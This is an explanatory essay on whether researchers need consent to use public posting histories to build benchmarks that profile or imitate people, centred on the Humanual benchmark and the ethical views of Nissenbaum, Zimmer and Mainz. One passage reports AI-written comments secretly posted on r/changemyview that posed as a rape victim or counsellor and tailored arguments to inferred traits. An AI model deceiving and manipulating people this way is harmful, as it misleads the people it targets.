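# Privacy and consent when public posting histories are used to test how well language models can profile people

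## How posting histories become tests for language models

A user-modelling benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that tests how well a language model infers, tracks or imitates individual people. Researchers build many of these benchmarks from posting histories, which are the posts, comments, reviews or reactions that one account has left in public over time on sites such as Reddit, YouTube, Bluesky or Weibo. The people who wrote this material almost never agreed to this use, and most of them have probably never heard of it. Researchers, ethicists and lawyers disagree about whether anyone should have asked for their consent. Much of that disagreement is about how the tests use people's comments.

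Profiles and personas are different, though researchers often use the two words interchangeably. A profile is a description of one person's traits, interests or style, drawn from their posting history. A persona is a description that someone instructs a model to act out, and it may be based on one person, a group or nobody real. A profile becomes a persona once it goes into a model's instructions. Choi's *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* compares the persona to an identity card, because changing the card makes the model play a different user.

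### Guessing traits and imitating people

Trait inference means guessing a trait, such as age, income or politics, that a person may never have stated. The model reads the person's posting history and names the trait, and the researchers check the guess against a label. The labels in PersonalReddit, for instance, came from people who read the Reddit accounts.

User simulation means having a model write or act as a given person would. To test this, researchers hide one of the person's real comments, show the model what came before it, and measure how closely the model's version matches the original. For *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the researchers gave a model one Reddit account's past conversations and its user ID, and instructed the model to continue as that user. Other tests that draw on Reddit evaluate whole simulated discussions rather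 than imitations of one person. *ThreadBench* (2026), for example, contains 9,817 real threads.

In practice, researchers combine trait inference with simulation. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, tested simulation on users of X and on readers who comment at RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. As a preparatory step in one version of the test, a large model inferred each user's traits from up to 30 comments and wrote a biography, including age, location, education and occupation where possible. Another version gave the simulator the raw comments without a biography. One simulator, trained on 3,800 English-language users, did almost equally well either way. Its average distance from the real reply, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.399 with the comment history alone and 0.397 with the biography added.

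The authors conclude that the trained model infers what a person is like from their comments and has little need for a written description. If so, a rule against writing profiles would not stop models from profiling people. But the same experiment also suggests that the result may depend little on the individual user, since a simulator trained with no information about the user scored 0.418. The topic and the site's conventions seem to account for most of what it got right.

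Simulated comments have become hard to spot. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), human judges choosing between real Reddit replies and the best simulated ones did little better than chance, though the paper cautions that Reddit was harder to judge than chatbot conversations. A model can write comments that pass for human without being able to reproduce what a particular person said, which is a harder task.

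### Inside one benchmark

Humanual belongs to a group of benchmarks that includes BluePrint, StreamProfileBench and RedditPersona. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in March 2026, together with HumanLM, a simulator trained on it. The team, from Stanford, New York University and the consultancy Accenture, published enough of its prompts to show how each step works. The work is mainstream enough that ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, lists the paper among its 2026 posters.

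The benchmark joins six datasets, with about 26,000 users and 216,000 responses between them.

| Dataset | Where the text comes from | Users | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos | 10,900 | 43,273 |
| Book | Amazon book reviews | 209 | 40,136 |
| Opinion | Reddit comments on personal quarrels | 4,567 | 45,716 |
| Politics | Medium comments on political blog posts | 5,303 | 50,273 |
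| Chat | Conversations with AI assistants (WildChat) | 4,801 | 29,334 |
| Email | Emails from the Enron company | 399 | 7,577 |

The email rows contain messages that staff at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, wrote to particular recipients, and the chat rows contain what WildChat users typed to a machine. Neither group was posting to an audience, but the authors count both collections as public sources because researchers can obtain them. Excluding both groups leaves about 21,000 people with posting histories. The Reddit users among them come from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and strangers judge who was in the wrong.

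The researchers gave each user's earliest comments, 20 at most, to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and had it fill in a form covering demographics, interests, values, communication style and statistics such as typical comment length. They did not profile the chat users, because WildChat offers no precise way to tell one user from another. For interests, values and style, the model must supply eight to twelve phrases each, with quotations from the person's comments as evidence. For demographics, it must not guess, and it enters "NA" for anything the user has not stated outright. It may do arithmetic, so someone who mentioned being 34 in a comment from 2019 and last posted in 2024 is recorded as 39. The researchers give a minimum of 10 to 20 responses per user, but their own statistics put the YouTube commenters at about four each, so some of these profiles are probably based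 on very few comments.

The rule against guessing was not always followed. Hugging Face's *humanlm opinion*, the public page for the version of HumanLM trained on the Reddit users, includes a sample profile showing how to run the model. The profile gives the person's likely age band, inferred from their child's age, and records that the child is neurodivergent. It also copies phrases from comments word for word. One sample cannot show how often such guesses occur across the 4,567 profiles.

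The researchers sorted the videos, articles and threads by date and kept the latest for the test, so that the simulator would not have trained on them. To predict a hidden comment, the simulator receives the profile, the post and any earlier comments, along with an instruction to behave as a real human user, and writes a reply.

A judge model compares that reply with what the person wrote. In the final test the judge is Claude Haiku again; during training it was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The judge picks out one to three key points in the real comment, gives each a mark between 0 and 1 for how well the simulated reply reflects it, and averages the marks into a coverage figure *C*. It then subtracts a penalty *P*, also between 0 and 1, for irrelevant or invented extras:

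score = max(0, min(1, *C* − *P*))

Suppose a real commenter sides with the poster, blames the mother-in-law and suggests moving out. A simulated reply that gives the same verdict, partly matches the blame and omits the advice has *C* = (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. If it also includes a made-up anecdote, a 0.2 penalty lowers its score to 0.3.

The judge also marks six things that lie beneath the wording, which the authors call states:

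- belief, a general assumption about how people or the world work
- goal, what the writer wants the comment to achieve
- emotion, with its strength and its target
- value, what the writer thinks ought to matter
- stance, agreement or disagreement with something in particular
- communication, the tone and structure of the comment

A person's stance can conflict with their values, as when someone who prizes honesty tells a child that Santa Claus is real. HumanLM learns to write down such states before it replies. During training, it generates several descriptions of, for example, the user's emotion. The judge scores them side by side against the real comment, and training reinforces the better ones. So a benchmark for imitating people also trains a model to infer what they believe and feel. Training treats the judge's reading of the comment as correct, without checking it against the commenter's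 own account.

The scores are low on the scale of 0 to 100. HumanLM averaged 13.2 and reached 25.6 on the Reddit users, while the model it started from averaged 9.5. A second judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ranked the simulators in the same order on the Medium data, which reduces the concern that Claude favours replies built on profiles it wrote itself. HumanLM has only eight billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current systems could do with the same histories.

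Withholding information seems to give a person limited protection. Choi notes that people restrict what they share for privacy reasons, and treats this as an engineering problem, addressed by hiding each profile field 60% of the time during training. With only one field left at test time, HumanLM kept 86 to 90% of its full score on the Reddit data. The model may fill gaps well, or it may equally have made little use of the profile all along, because replies on that forum resemble one another. The result that Schwager and colleagues got without any user information supports the second explanation.

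The team first spent a month working with comments that a model had invented, as Wu and Khatua recount in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* The invented commenters agreed or disagreed for much the same few reasons, while real ones mocked the poster or analysed why Reddit had become so political. Training on 10,000 invented responses steadily raised the score, but the same procedure on about 10,000 real ones barely changed it. A method could therefore appear to work on invented users and fail on real ones. Wu and Khatua limit the finding to their own case, and think a small amount of real data might still serve as a seed for better synthetic data.

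### Who agreed and who did not

The Humanual team did ask for consent in its user study. It paid 111 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, $9 each for a session of about half an hour. Each worker answered questions about personal values and habits, wrote a reply to a Reddit post, described the stance, emotion and beliefs behind it, and rated how closely three simulated replies resembled their own. Before starting, workers had to tick a box agreeing that the researchers would collect their answers and share them publicly as research data. Anyone who didn't want to take part could close the window, and the instructions warned against giving real names. This comes close to the usual meaning of informed consent, which is agreement given freely, for a stated use, by someone who knows what it involves.

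Wu and colleagues do not report getting consent from the platform users whose comments make up the benchmark, but they write that they de-identified all user data to protect privacy. The sample post shown to workers in the study was a parent's account of a family falling-out, with details about a spouse, a daughter and two stepdaughters. The workers had agreed to the release of what they wrote about this family, but the paper contains no sign that anyone in the family gave any consent.

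The difference arises because the workers wrote new text at the researchers' request, while the comments already existed. The dispute is mainly about whether that justifies asking 111 people and not the other 21,000. Schwager and colleagues are more open about the lack of consent. They state that their X users gave no explicit informed consent to having models replicate the way they communicate, and they warn that fabricated posts could be attributed to real people.

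"De-identified" is also an imprecise term. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, but someone with extra information can still work out who a record is about, which is called re-identification. Data is anonymous only if nobody likely to try could reasonably re-identify the people in it. Humanual keeps timestamps, post IDs and user IDs alongside the exact words of each comment, so "pseudonymised" looks like the better description.

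### Where a comment travels

After someone posts a comment, several parties handle it before a stranger runs a test on it, and the person who posted it might reasonably object at one stage but not at another.

1. Collection. Researchers copy comments from the site, together with the posts and replies around them. From then on, deleting a comment on Reddit no longer deletes every copy.
2. Profiling. Remarks made months or years apart, to different people, become a single description of one person.
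3. Labelling. Someone settles what the right answers are. Human readers may do it for traits such as age; in Humanual a model does it for emotions and values. The poster has no chance to correct either.
4. Sending to a model provider. The Humanual team put users' words through models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Recipe*, the setup guide for the code, lists Anthropic and OpenAI access keys as a requirement for the judging step, so teams that repeat the training send the comments out again.
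5. Release. The team placed all six datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Conditions on such releases vary a good deal. The terms of *OP Reddit User*, a separate dataset on the same site, forbid recipients to re-identify or profile anyone in it, to publish verbatim quotations or to pass the data on.
6. Reuse. FriendliAI, a commercial host, also lists the Reddit-trained model, sample profile included. In October 2026 Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, ran the Medium users' profiles and comments through a different judge. Their own simulator had learned from prediction-market prices, so even a method that avoids individual histories in training fell back on them for testing. Their ethics statement notes that the work involved no collection of new personal data. That is true, and it means that a later team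 can use the histories without the question of consent coming up again.

Using posting histories as tests affects more people than those who posted the comments. Each Reddit comment in Humanual responds to one of 992 stories, and the people who wrote those stories are part of the test whether or not they are also among its 4,567 users. Their stories mention partners, children, in-laws and employers who did not choose to post. The child in the sample profile also did not choose to post, but appears in a model's documentation because a parent once gave advice to a stranger. The model's makers suggest using it to predict how audiences will react to articles or policies, and anyone in such an audience has a stake in whether the prediction is right, even if none of their comments are in the data.

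People who accept these facts still disagree about whether researchers need consent. Some hold that researchers may use public posts without asking, because the writers put them where anyone could read them. Others answer that people who agree to be read have not agreed to be profiled or imitated, and that researchers need separate consent for this. A more pragmatic group holds that researchers can rarely ask thousands of account holders, and that safeguards such as removing identifiers and restricting access can replace consent. The strictest position would limit these tests to volunteers and fictional people.

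## The view that public posts may be used without asking

Many researchers who study social media assume they may use public posts without asking. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* reviewed 108 health care studies and found that researchers reported getting consent in only 14. In another 21, the researchers wrote that consent was unnecessary because the posts were public or the work involved no human participants. More than half of the studies did not mention consent.

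Teams that work with language models give similar reasons. *Recon* (2026), a paper on modelling individual users, says that all its data "is already publicly accessible", including the comments of pseudonymous Reddit users. *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (2026) says that its team did not seek approval from an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people, because their institution's guidelines do not count analysing public, anonymised comments without contacting anyone as research on human subjects. United States rules contain a similar exemption.

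Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The author of a post chose a public audience and could have used a private channel.
2. Anyone may read what is public, and anyone who may read it may also analyse it.
3. A benchmark studies text, and its builders do not intervene in anyone's life.
4. The results benefit many people, while each poster loses little or nothing.

If all this is true, researchers wrong nobody by using the posts and don't need permission. Posters are then "authors of public written content" rather than participants in a study, a distinction that *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* reports from its literature review. The practical arguments are weaker in one respect, because people who say that asking is impossible or would spoil the sample may accept that researchers should otherwise ask.

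### Reddit users with a bipolar diagnosis

Jagfeld, Lobban and colleagues (2021) used both kinds of argument in *Understanding who uses Reddit*, a study of Reddit users with bipolar disorder, who had a good deal to lose. The Lancaster University team included practising clinical psychologists and regularly consulted people with the disorder. Other researchers were already studying bipolar disorder through Reddit posts but knew little about who had written them, so it was unclear whom their findings applied to.

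The team searched Reddit for people who reported a professional diagnosis and found 19,685 accounts. They then downloaded those accounts' posts on every subject, about 21.4 million over 13 years, and used software to estimate the users' ages, genders and countries.

They did not ask any of these people for consent. They explain that researchers disagree about when social media research needs it, mainly because it is hard to tell whether a post was made in a public or a private setting. Reddit's privacy policy explicitly allowed outsiders to copy posts through its API, which lets programs fetch data from the site. Asking hundreds or thousands of users afterwards is often infeasible, and ethical guidelines at the time allowed research without explicit consent if it protected anonymity. A university research ethics committee approved the study in May 2019.

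Jagfeld and colleagues also question how well users know what the privacy policy allows. This seriously weakens their case, because a policy that users have not read can show that Reddit permitted the copying but not that users agreed to it. Their remaining reasons for not asking are that it was infeasible and that users were anonymous, but the anonymity was incomplete. They published only paraphrased excerpts because a web search for someone's exact words often reveals the username. The dataset contains the exact words, so they share it only on request and under conditions.

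### What people accept by posting

Some material that researchers call public has a restricted audience. In 2016, researchers released data on about 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. Sophos' *Published personal data on 70000 OkCupid users taken down after DMCA order* (2016) explained that people had to log in and answer the same questions themselves before they could see a user's answers. Even so, one of the researchers answered a question about anonymity with "Data is already public." Defenders of using public posts can reject this release and keep their argument, because the OkCupid users had not chosen an unrestricted audience. Reddit users had chosen one, since anyone could read the site without registering when Jagfeld and colleagues collected their data.

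Someone who posts on an open forum accepts that strangers will read the post. It is less clear that they accept whatever a reader can work out from it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, trace the permissive view to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that people waive their right to privacy over a picture if they leave it, even by accident, where others can hardly avoid seeing it. The same reasoning seems to cover anything a viewer can infer from the picture.

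Rumbold and Wilson object that nobody can waive a right by accident. They imagine an actress who puts her DNA online to promote medical research without realising that it reveals a rare disorder. A geneticist notices and tells the newspapers. They think he violates her privacy, because she chose to publish her DNA but not to reveal her illness.

In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched Radar, an app that scanned people's tweets for signs of distress and alerted followers who had signed up for it. The charity said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. Within days people had started a petition against the app, and Samaritans withdrew it nine days after launch. The protest shows that people can object to an inference about their mental health even when it comes from public posts, though it does not prove that Radar violated anyone's rights.

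*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) gives the strongest reply. Mainz's Inference Principle holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, learns that owners of that truck usually vote Republican, and infers how Jones votes. Each step is innocent, so Mainz cannot see how Tim could have violated Jones's right to privacy. He argues that if Rumbold and Wilson were right, and Tim knew he could not help making the inference, Tim would have to avoid finding out what Jones drives.

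Rumbold and Wilson accept some strange results of this kind, but they limit the duty to cases where there is reason to think the person wanted the fact kept private, and they allow other moral considerations to outweigh it. They also think the right to privacy does not protect people from judgements of their character. By this standard, a profile that describes someone's comments as blunt would probably be acceptable, while one that infers an illness they never mentioned would need a strong justification.

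Mainz's view seems more plausible for conclusions that people draw in their own heads, but it does not fully justify what benchmark builders do. His principle requires that they obtained the information legitimately, and he takes no position on what counts as legitimate. Privacy law has its own test for data that people have made public. His principle also covers only the inference itself, so publishing thousands of profiles, or training a model to write as the people in them, needs a separate defence. Even *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, which denies that anyone has a right to stop others acquiring information about them, accepts that there can be rights against particular uses of it.

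### Totals and individuals

Researchers often argue that the posts they use are already public and also promise to report only totals. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025), a study of r/conspiracy, notes that the posts were already visible and that it published only aggregate results, without usernames or verbatim quotations. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of Reddit's AI search, also reports results mainly in aggregate. The argument is persuasive in such cases because readers learn something about a forum and almost nothing about any one member.

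A user-modelling benchmark cannot work this way throughout, because it has to keep each person's comments together. Its defenders can answer that the published result is still a total. Readers cannot learn anything about an individual commenter from HumanLM's average score, for instance. This answer defends the paper well, but not the dataset released with it, which contains a separate history and profile for each person.

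Wrong guesses about users may partly cancel out in a group total, but in an individual's profile each one is a false statement about that person. In the bipolar study, Jagfeld and colleagues wanted to know what proportion of the group were women, and reasoned that wrong guesses about gender would do little harm because they would not use the labels to target individuals. Many of the labels were guesses. The software found a stated age for only 11.5% of users, and a model that estimated age from language raised the coverage to 68%. That model chose the right age group for 61% of the users whom the researchers checked by hand.

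Some researchers who rely on public posts limit how they analyse or share them. *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset of Bluesky posts, analyses types of behaviour instead of individual profiles and acknowledges that users had not explicitly consented to research. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares parents' and teenagers' posts, withholds its labelled data because releasing it would make it easier to profile individual adolescents. Defenders of using public posts without asking can say that taking precautions against misuse by other people does not mean the original research was wrong. But the precautions are hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone may analyse public posts however they like.

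### Research that leaves people alone

Some people who were angry about AI research have supported the claim that benchmarks do not intervene in anyone's life. In 2025, moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators called the design of OpenAI's persuasion research more ethical because it used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts rather than experimenting on people without their consent.

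But the moderators also complained about profiling. The Zurich team had used a model to infer posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories, and then tailored its arguments to those traits. A trait-inference benchmark involves the inference but not the tailoring. The moderators objected to the two together, so it is unclear from their statement whether they would accept profiling alone.

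Critics can rightly add that a benchmark helps people build tools that later affect others, but this is a poor reason to ask the people in the dataset for consent. A better profiling tool can be used on anyone, and consent from 21,000 commenters would not protect the millions of people outside the dataset.

The supposed public benefit of this research matters mainly if the research harms posters in some way, because harmless research hardly needs that justification. The most ambitious version of the public benefit argument comes from medicine. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, start from a duty to help others when doing so takes little sacrifice, and conclude that researchers should be able to use medical records without consent when the risk is minimal. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent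 for health record research*, replies that much research never prevents any harm, and that people could prevent more harm in other ways, such as donating blood.

User simulators are less directly connected to saving lives. Wu and colleagues hope theirs will help psychologists understand behaviour, but they also list generating training data and evaluating recommender systems among the uses for simulators. A general appeal to the public good cannot justify all these uses equally.

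### Whether researchers could ask

Asking is often difficult because accounts are pseudonymous and some of their owners have left the site. Contact can also be unwelcome. For *What Parents Can See*, asking would have meant approaching many minors about sensitive disclosures. *Experiences of giving birth during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which studied comments about childbirth, argues that asking every commenter would invade their privacy and make them feel watched. This is a better argument than inconvenience, and it applies strongly to the bipolar study, where a request for consent would have told people that strangers had searched for their diagnosis.

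The size of a dataset alone is a weaker reason for not asking. *The Community Archive* (2026) contains more than five million posts from X, all included with their authors' consent after people were invited to opt in. It shows that a large collection can begin with consent, though not that researchers could trace everyone in an existing dataset. Humanual is far smaller, and only 209 people wrote all of its book reviews. Whether asking is practical depends partly on how researchers choose to build a dataset.

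Another worry is that people who agree may differ from those who refuse or never answer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that requiring consent can therefore distort medical findings and lead to avoidable deaths. Ploug answers that a difference between the groups matters only if it changes the result. Studies disagree on whether it does, and researchers can sometimes correct for the bias statistically.

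Samples collected without consent can also be unrepresentative. Jagfeld and colleagues estimated that 82% of their users lived in the United States, which supplied about half of Reddit's traffic. For benchmarks, the main concern is whether using volunteers would change which model ranks first, and Humanual's user study offers a little evidence. All 111 workers had consented, and they rated HumanLM's reply closest to their own 41% of the time, compared with 31% for the model it started from and 28% for one trained by a more standard method. HumanLM also ranked first on the public comments. The other two models swapped places, but the gap between them in the user study was only about three workers. The comparison is rough because the workers' profiles came from questionnaires rather than old comments, but it gives no sign that using volunteers would have changed which model ranked first.

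### Journalists, biographers and historians

Journalists quote public statements without permission, biographers infer their subjects' motives, and historians read letters whose writers never expected them to be studied. Defenders of this view can reasonably ask why computer scientists should need more permission than people in these professions. A newspaper article that names someone may also expose that person far more than a study that includes them as one unnamed record among thousands.

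The comparison works best for people with a public role. A journalist examines a politician's record because the public has an interest in that particular politician. *Recon* used transcripts of public figures speaking at public events, which fit the comparison much better than the comments by pseudonymous Reddit users that it also used. Humanual needed people who had written enough comments, and other such commenters would have served just as well.

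Historians also study ordinary people, often simply because their records survive, so this difference does not invalidate the comparison. But many of those people are dead, and living people who appear in a newspaper can usually read the article and dispute it. A Reddit user whom a model has labelled resentful or devout will probably never find out. The comparison therefore gives good support for reading and interpreting public posts, but less for labelling private people who cannot reply. It gives the least support for user simulation, because a journalist who invented comments for a living person would have to present them as fiction.

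## The view that profiling someone needs its own consent

People who hold this view accept that anyone may read a public post, but they think researchers should ask before using someone's posts to describe or imitate them. They argue that posting in public is not consent to this, and that profiling affects people in ways that reading does not.

### What people agree to by posting

To give informed consent, a person must be told about the study, understand it, freely agree to its stated purpose and be able to withdraw later. Posting a comment meets few of these conditions.

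People get no information about the study when they post, and it usually does not exist yet. A site's terms may mention research, but people rarely take this in. Norval and Henderson (2017), in *Contextual Consent*, cite work on a mobile app where few users knew they were taking part in an academic trial, although this was in the terms and conditions. It is even harder for people to understand what they are agreeing to. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies cannot fix this kind of consent, because it assumes that people can grasp every relevant fact when they agree. Someone who posted a comment in 2015 could hardly have foreseen that a language model would estimate their income from it.

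People choose freely whether to post, since nobody has to comment on a stranger's family quarrel. But they can refuse profiling only by not posting publicly, so a single choice has to settle both whether they post and whether they can be profiled.

Rumbold and Wilson give an example of access granted for one purpose. Someone going on holiday gives a neighbour the garden key so that he can water the flowers. The key also lets him reach the swimming pool, but if he swims there against the owner's wishes, he violates the owner's rights. The analogy with public comments is imperfect, because the neighbour knows what the key is for, whereas few people say what their comments may be used for.

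Deleting a comment does not withdraw it from a study, because researchers still have their copies. A benchmark also has to stay fixed, since scores from before and after someone withdrew would not be strictly comparable.

Posting therefore falls well short of informed consent, though some people still read it as permission. In research that Norval and Henderson cite, many respondents felt that people who failed to protect their data had consented to its analysis. By that standard, people who know little about the internet or share more than they realise would count as having consented. But many defenders of using public posts think researchers need no consent at all, so their opponents have to explain why profiling differs morally from reading.

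### Contextual integrity

The best-known explanation is contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that privacy depends on whether information follows legitimate norms, not on whether it stays secret. Each social context, such as health care, education or politics, has its own norms about where information may go. A doctor can share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist without any loss of privacy, but sharing it with the patient's employer would break the norms of health care.

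A norm of this kind specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the conditions of transfer (Nissenbaum's "transmission principle"). In an invented example, a woman answers a question in an advice forum for people who look after elderly parents. She writes that she cut her working week to three days when her father moved in and came to resent her brother for not helping. Researchers later collect her comments. A model adds "household income: below average" to her profile, and the benchmark counts this as correct because a human reader had guessed the same.

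| | In the forum | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The researchers who copied her comment |
| Recipient | The person who asked, and anyone reading the thread | The company that runs the model, and every team that downloads the dataset |
| Subject | The woman as a fellow carer, with her father and brother | The woman as one test case among thousands |
| Type of information | Advice from experience | An estimate of her income |
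| Conditions of transfer | She offers it to help someone, sees the replies and can edit or delete it | The researchers do not tell her, and she cannot correct the estimate |

The argument that the comment was already public addresses only part of this table. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in the street. Passers-by can see each other, but people on camera cannot see who is watching them.

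Breaking existing norms counts against a practice but doesn't prove it wrong. Nissenbaum also asks who gains and who loses, which moral and political values are at stake, and whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the context. In the carers' forum, people who expected strangers to estimate their incomes might leave out the details that make advice useful. Norval and Henderson cite studies in which people's sense of their audience affected how much they censored themselves and how much emotion they showed. But this argument is weaker when researchers are discreet, because carers who never hear about the benchmark will go on writing as before.

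Contextual integrity also treats consent as only one possible condition for transferring information, alongside confidentiality, legal duty, sale and many others. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, think that older theories of privacy, which focused on individual control, no longer hold. Someone who uses contextual integrity to defend a consent rule therefore has to show that the person's own agreement is the right condition for profiling in particular.

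### The Facebook dataset

Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, comes closer to a consent rule. He examined Tastes, Ties, and Time, a dataset that researchers from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released in September 2008. It covered a whole year group of 1,640 students at an unnamed American university. The project's research assistants could open the Facebook profiles of 1,446 of them, and saved details such as home state, politics, sexual interests, friendships and cultural tastes. The team then added university housing records. Facebook, the university and an ethics board all gave permission, but nobody asked the students for theirs.

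The researchers removed names and made recipients promise not to identify anyone. Within days, Zimmer had worked out that the university was Harvard from the team's remarks and the project's public codebook, which listed unusual degree subjects. He did not try to identify any students. The team suspended access that October, and the data was still offline when he published his article.

Jason Kaufman, who led the project, asked whether someone taking notes in a public square would need consent from everyone there. Zimmer calls the comparison false because an observer in a square meets people by chance, cannot watch everyone at once and records only what is visible. The Facebook team set out to follow a known group for four years and recorded things no passer-by could see.

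Zimmer identifies four privacy problems. The researchers amassed a great deal of personal information, used it for a new purpose without authorisation, and gave students no chance to correct errors. They may also have bypassed some students' privacy settings, because their assistants belonged to the university's Facebook network and could see profiles that outsiders could not. This last problem does not arise for comments on an open Reddit forum, but the other three can. Students had shared their details to socialise, and Zimmer argues that collecting and releasing such data without specific consent inevitably leads to uses they never authorised.

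Kaufman also asked what hackers would want with the data. Zimmer replies that this question treats privacy only as protection from harm. He draws on an older theory that taking people's information out of its intended setting and amassing it in a database offends their dignity, even if no harm follows. If he is right, a benchmark can wrong the people in it even when its data is perfectly secure. Readers who think a wrong requires harm will probably not be persuaded, and evidence about leaks or misuse could not settle that disagreement.

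### What a collected history reveals

A posting history can reveal things that no single post does. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the guest as a murderer, but anyone who hears both knows that he is one.

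A full Humanual profile is based on 20 comments, which form 190 pairs. Most pairs reveal nothing, but few people writing their twentieth comment check what it reveals alongside the previous 19.

Nissenbaum similarly argues that ten people glancing into someone's shopping cart on ten occasions do not affect that person's privacy the way one party recording the contents does. People objected to compiled profiles long before language models existed. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, describes Lotus Marketplace, a planned CD-ROM of actual and inferred details about roughly 120 million Americans, including their incomes and lifestyles. The companies behind it cancelled it in January 1991 after an estimated 30,000 letters of protest, though they insisted that it would not have violated privacy. Nissenbaum doubts that the victory achieved much, because people had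 not agreed on why the product was wrong and later databases went far beyond it.

The strength of this argument depends on the dataset. The bipolar study gathered an average of almost 1,100 posts per account, far more than Humanual has for its YouTube commenters. Reddit has long listed an account's comments on one page, so a curious reader could do some of the compiling by hand. But such a reader usually has a reason to be interested in that person, while researchers building a benchmark compile the histories of thousands of people in whom nobody had taken any interest.

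### Traits that nobody published

Compiling brings together facts that people published separately, but an inferred trait may appear nowhere in their posts. The woman in the carers' forum never mentioned her income, and the estimate of it did not exist until a person or model made it.

Nissenbaum describes a chain in which simple data leads to more revealing data. For example, a company that legitimately holds records of people's weight and exercise can use them to predict heart disease. Companies tend to assume that the loose rules for exercise records also cover the prediction. Nissenbaum disagrees, because norms depend on the type of information, and people expect medical confidentiality for heart disease. A model's ability to draw an inference therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should draw it.

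She does not claim that the stricter rules automatically apply to the exercise records too. But people sometimes tighten the rules for simple data once they learn what others can do with it, as happened with Social Security numbers in the United States after their role in identity fraud became known. Similarly, better profiling could justify stricter limits on collecting comments that nobody used to worry about.

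Some inferred labels do not match anything a person could have published. Data brokers invented the category "rural everlasting" for older, less educated rural people with little money. Humanual's model-written phrases about values and style may also describe users in terms they have never applied to themselves. The argument seems to apply to user simulation too, since a simulated comment attributes words to someone who never wrote them.

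Mainz rejects all of this reasoning. He holds that people who have information legitimately may infer anything from it. This principle resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps.

Mainz concedes, however, that his principle might not apply when a doctor asks someone for harmless-sounding facts, knowing that they reveal an illness and that the other person does not realise this. He says we might regard the doctor as having obtained the facts by deception. Benchmark builders do not deceive posters in this way, because they never ask them anything. But they also collect remarks to draw conclusions that the writers did not foresee, and it is not obvious that they are in a better position because they did not ask.

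The case for consent applies both to correct guesses, which can expose people, and to wrong ones, which can misdescribe them.

### How much the view would forbid

Rumbold and Wilson argue that a duty lapses when nobody could reasonably fulfil it. In their example, a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, but anyone who tastes the friend's coq au vin cannot help knowing at once that this is untrue. By the same reasoning, people could keep rights over what others infer from their posts without every reader needing consent for the guesses they constantly make about a commenter's age or politics. The exception does not cover benchmark builders, because they compile thousands of profiles deliberately.

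Contextual integrity offers a simpler answer. Forums exist for people to read each other's comments and form impressions, and checking someone's earlier comments before trusting their advice probably fits the norms too. Consent would be needed when someone compiles a posting history to describe or imitate its author for a purpose unrelated to the forum. Counting how often a forum mentions a drug would not need consent. Labelling the opinions in single comments without linking them to their authors is a borderline case.

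Norms that are unclear or changing are harder to deal with. D'Arcy and Young (2012), in *Ethics and social media*, point out that both personal and communal norms govern social media, and these can conflict. Nissenbaum admits that new technology can make it impossible to find an established norm for comparison. She then turns directly to interests, values and purposes, and says that other accounts of privacy that rely on social norms fare no better. This is a fair reply, but without a settled norm the consent view loses its easiest argument, which is that profiling breaks one. People who weigh the interests differently will also reach different answers.

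Unlike a theory based purely on custom, Nissenbaum's would not require us to accept profiling if it became so common that everyone expected it. Under her theory, established norms must pass the same moral tests as new practices. She allows that some may survive only because they suit powerful people.

A consent rule could also block research that protects posters. Testing what models can infer might help warn people about what their comments reveal, and the people most at risk may be among the least likely to volunteer. The main writers behind this view allow exceptions. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes share patients' information with public health officials against the patients' wishes, because preventing disease is one of the purposes of health care. Zimmer (2018) opposes blanket rules and says a ban on quoting tweets could be paternalistic towards people who carefully wrote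 them for the public.

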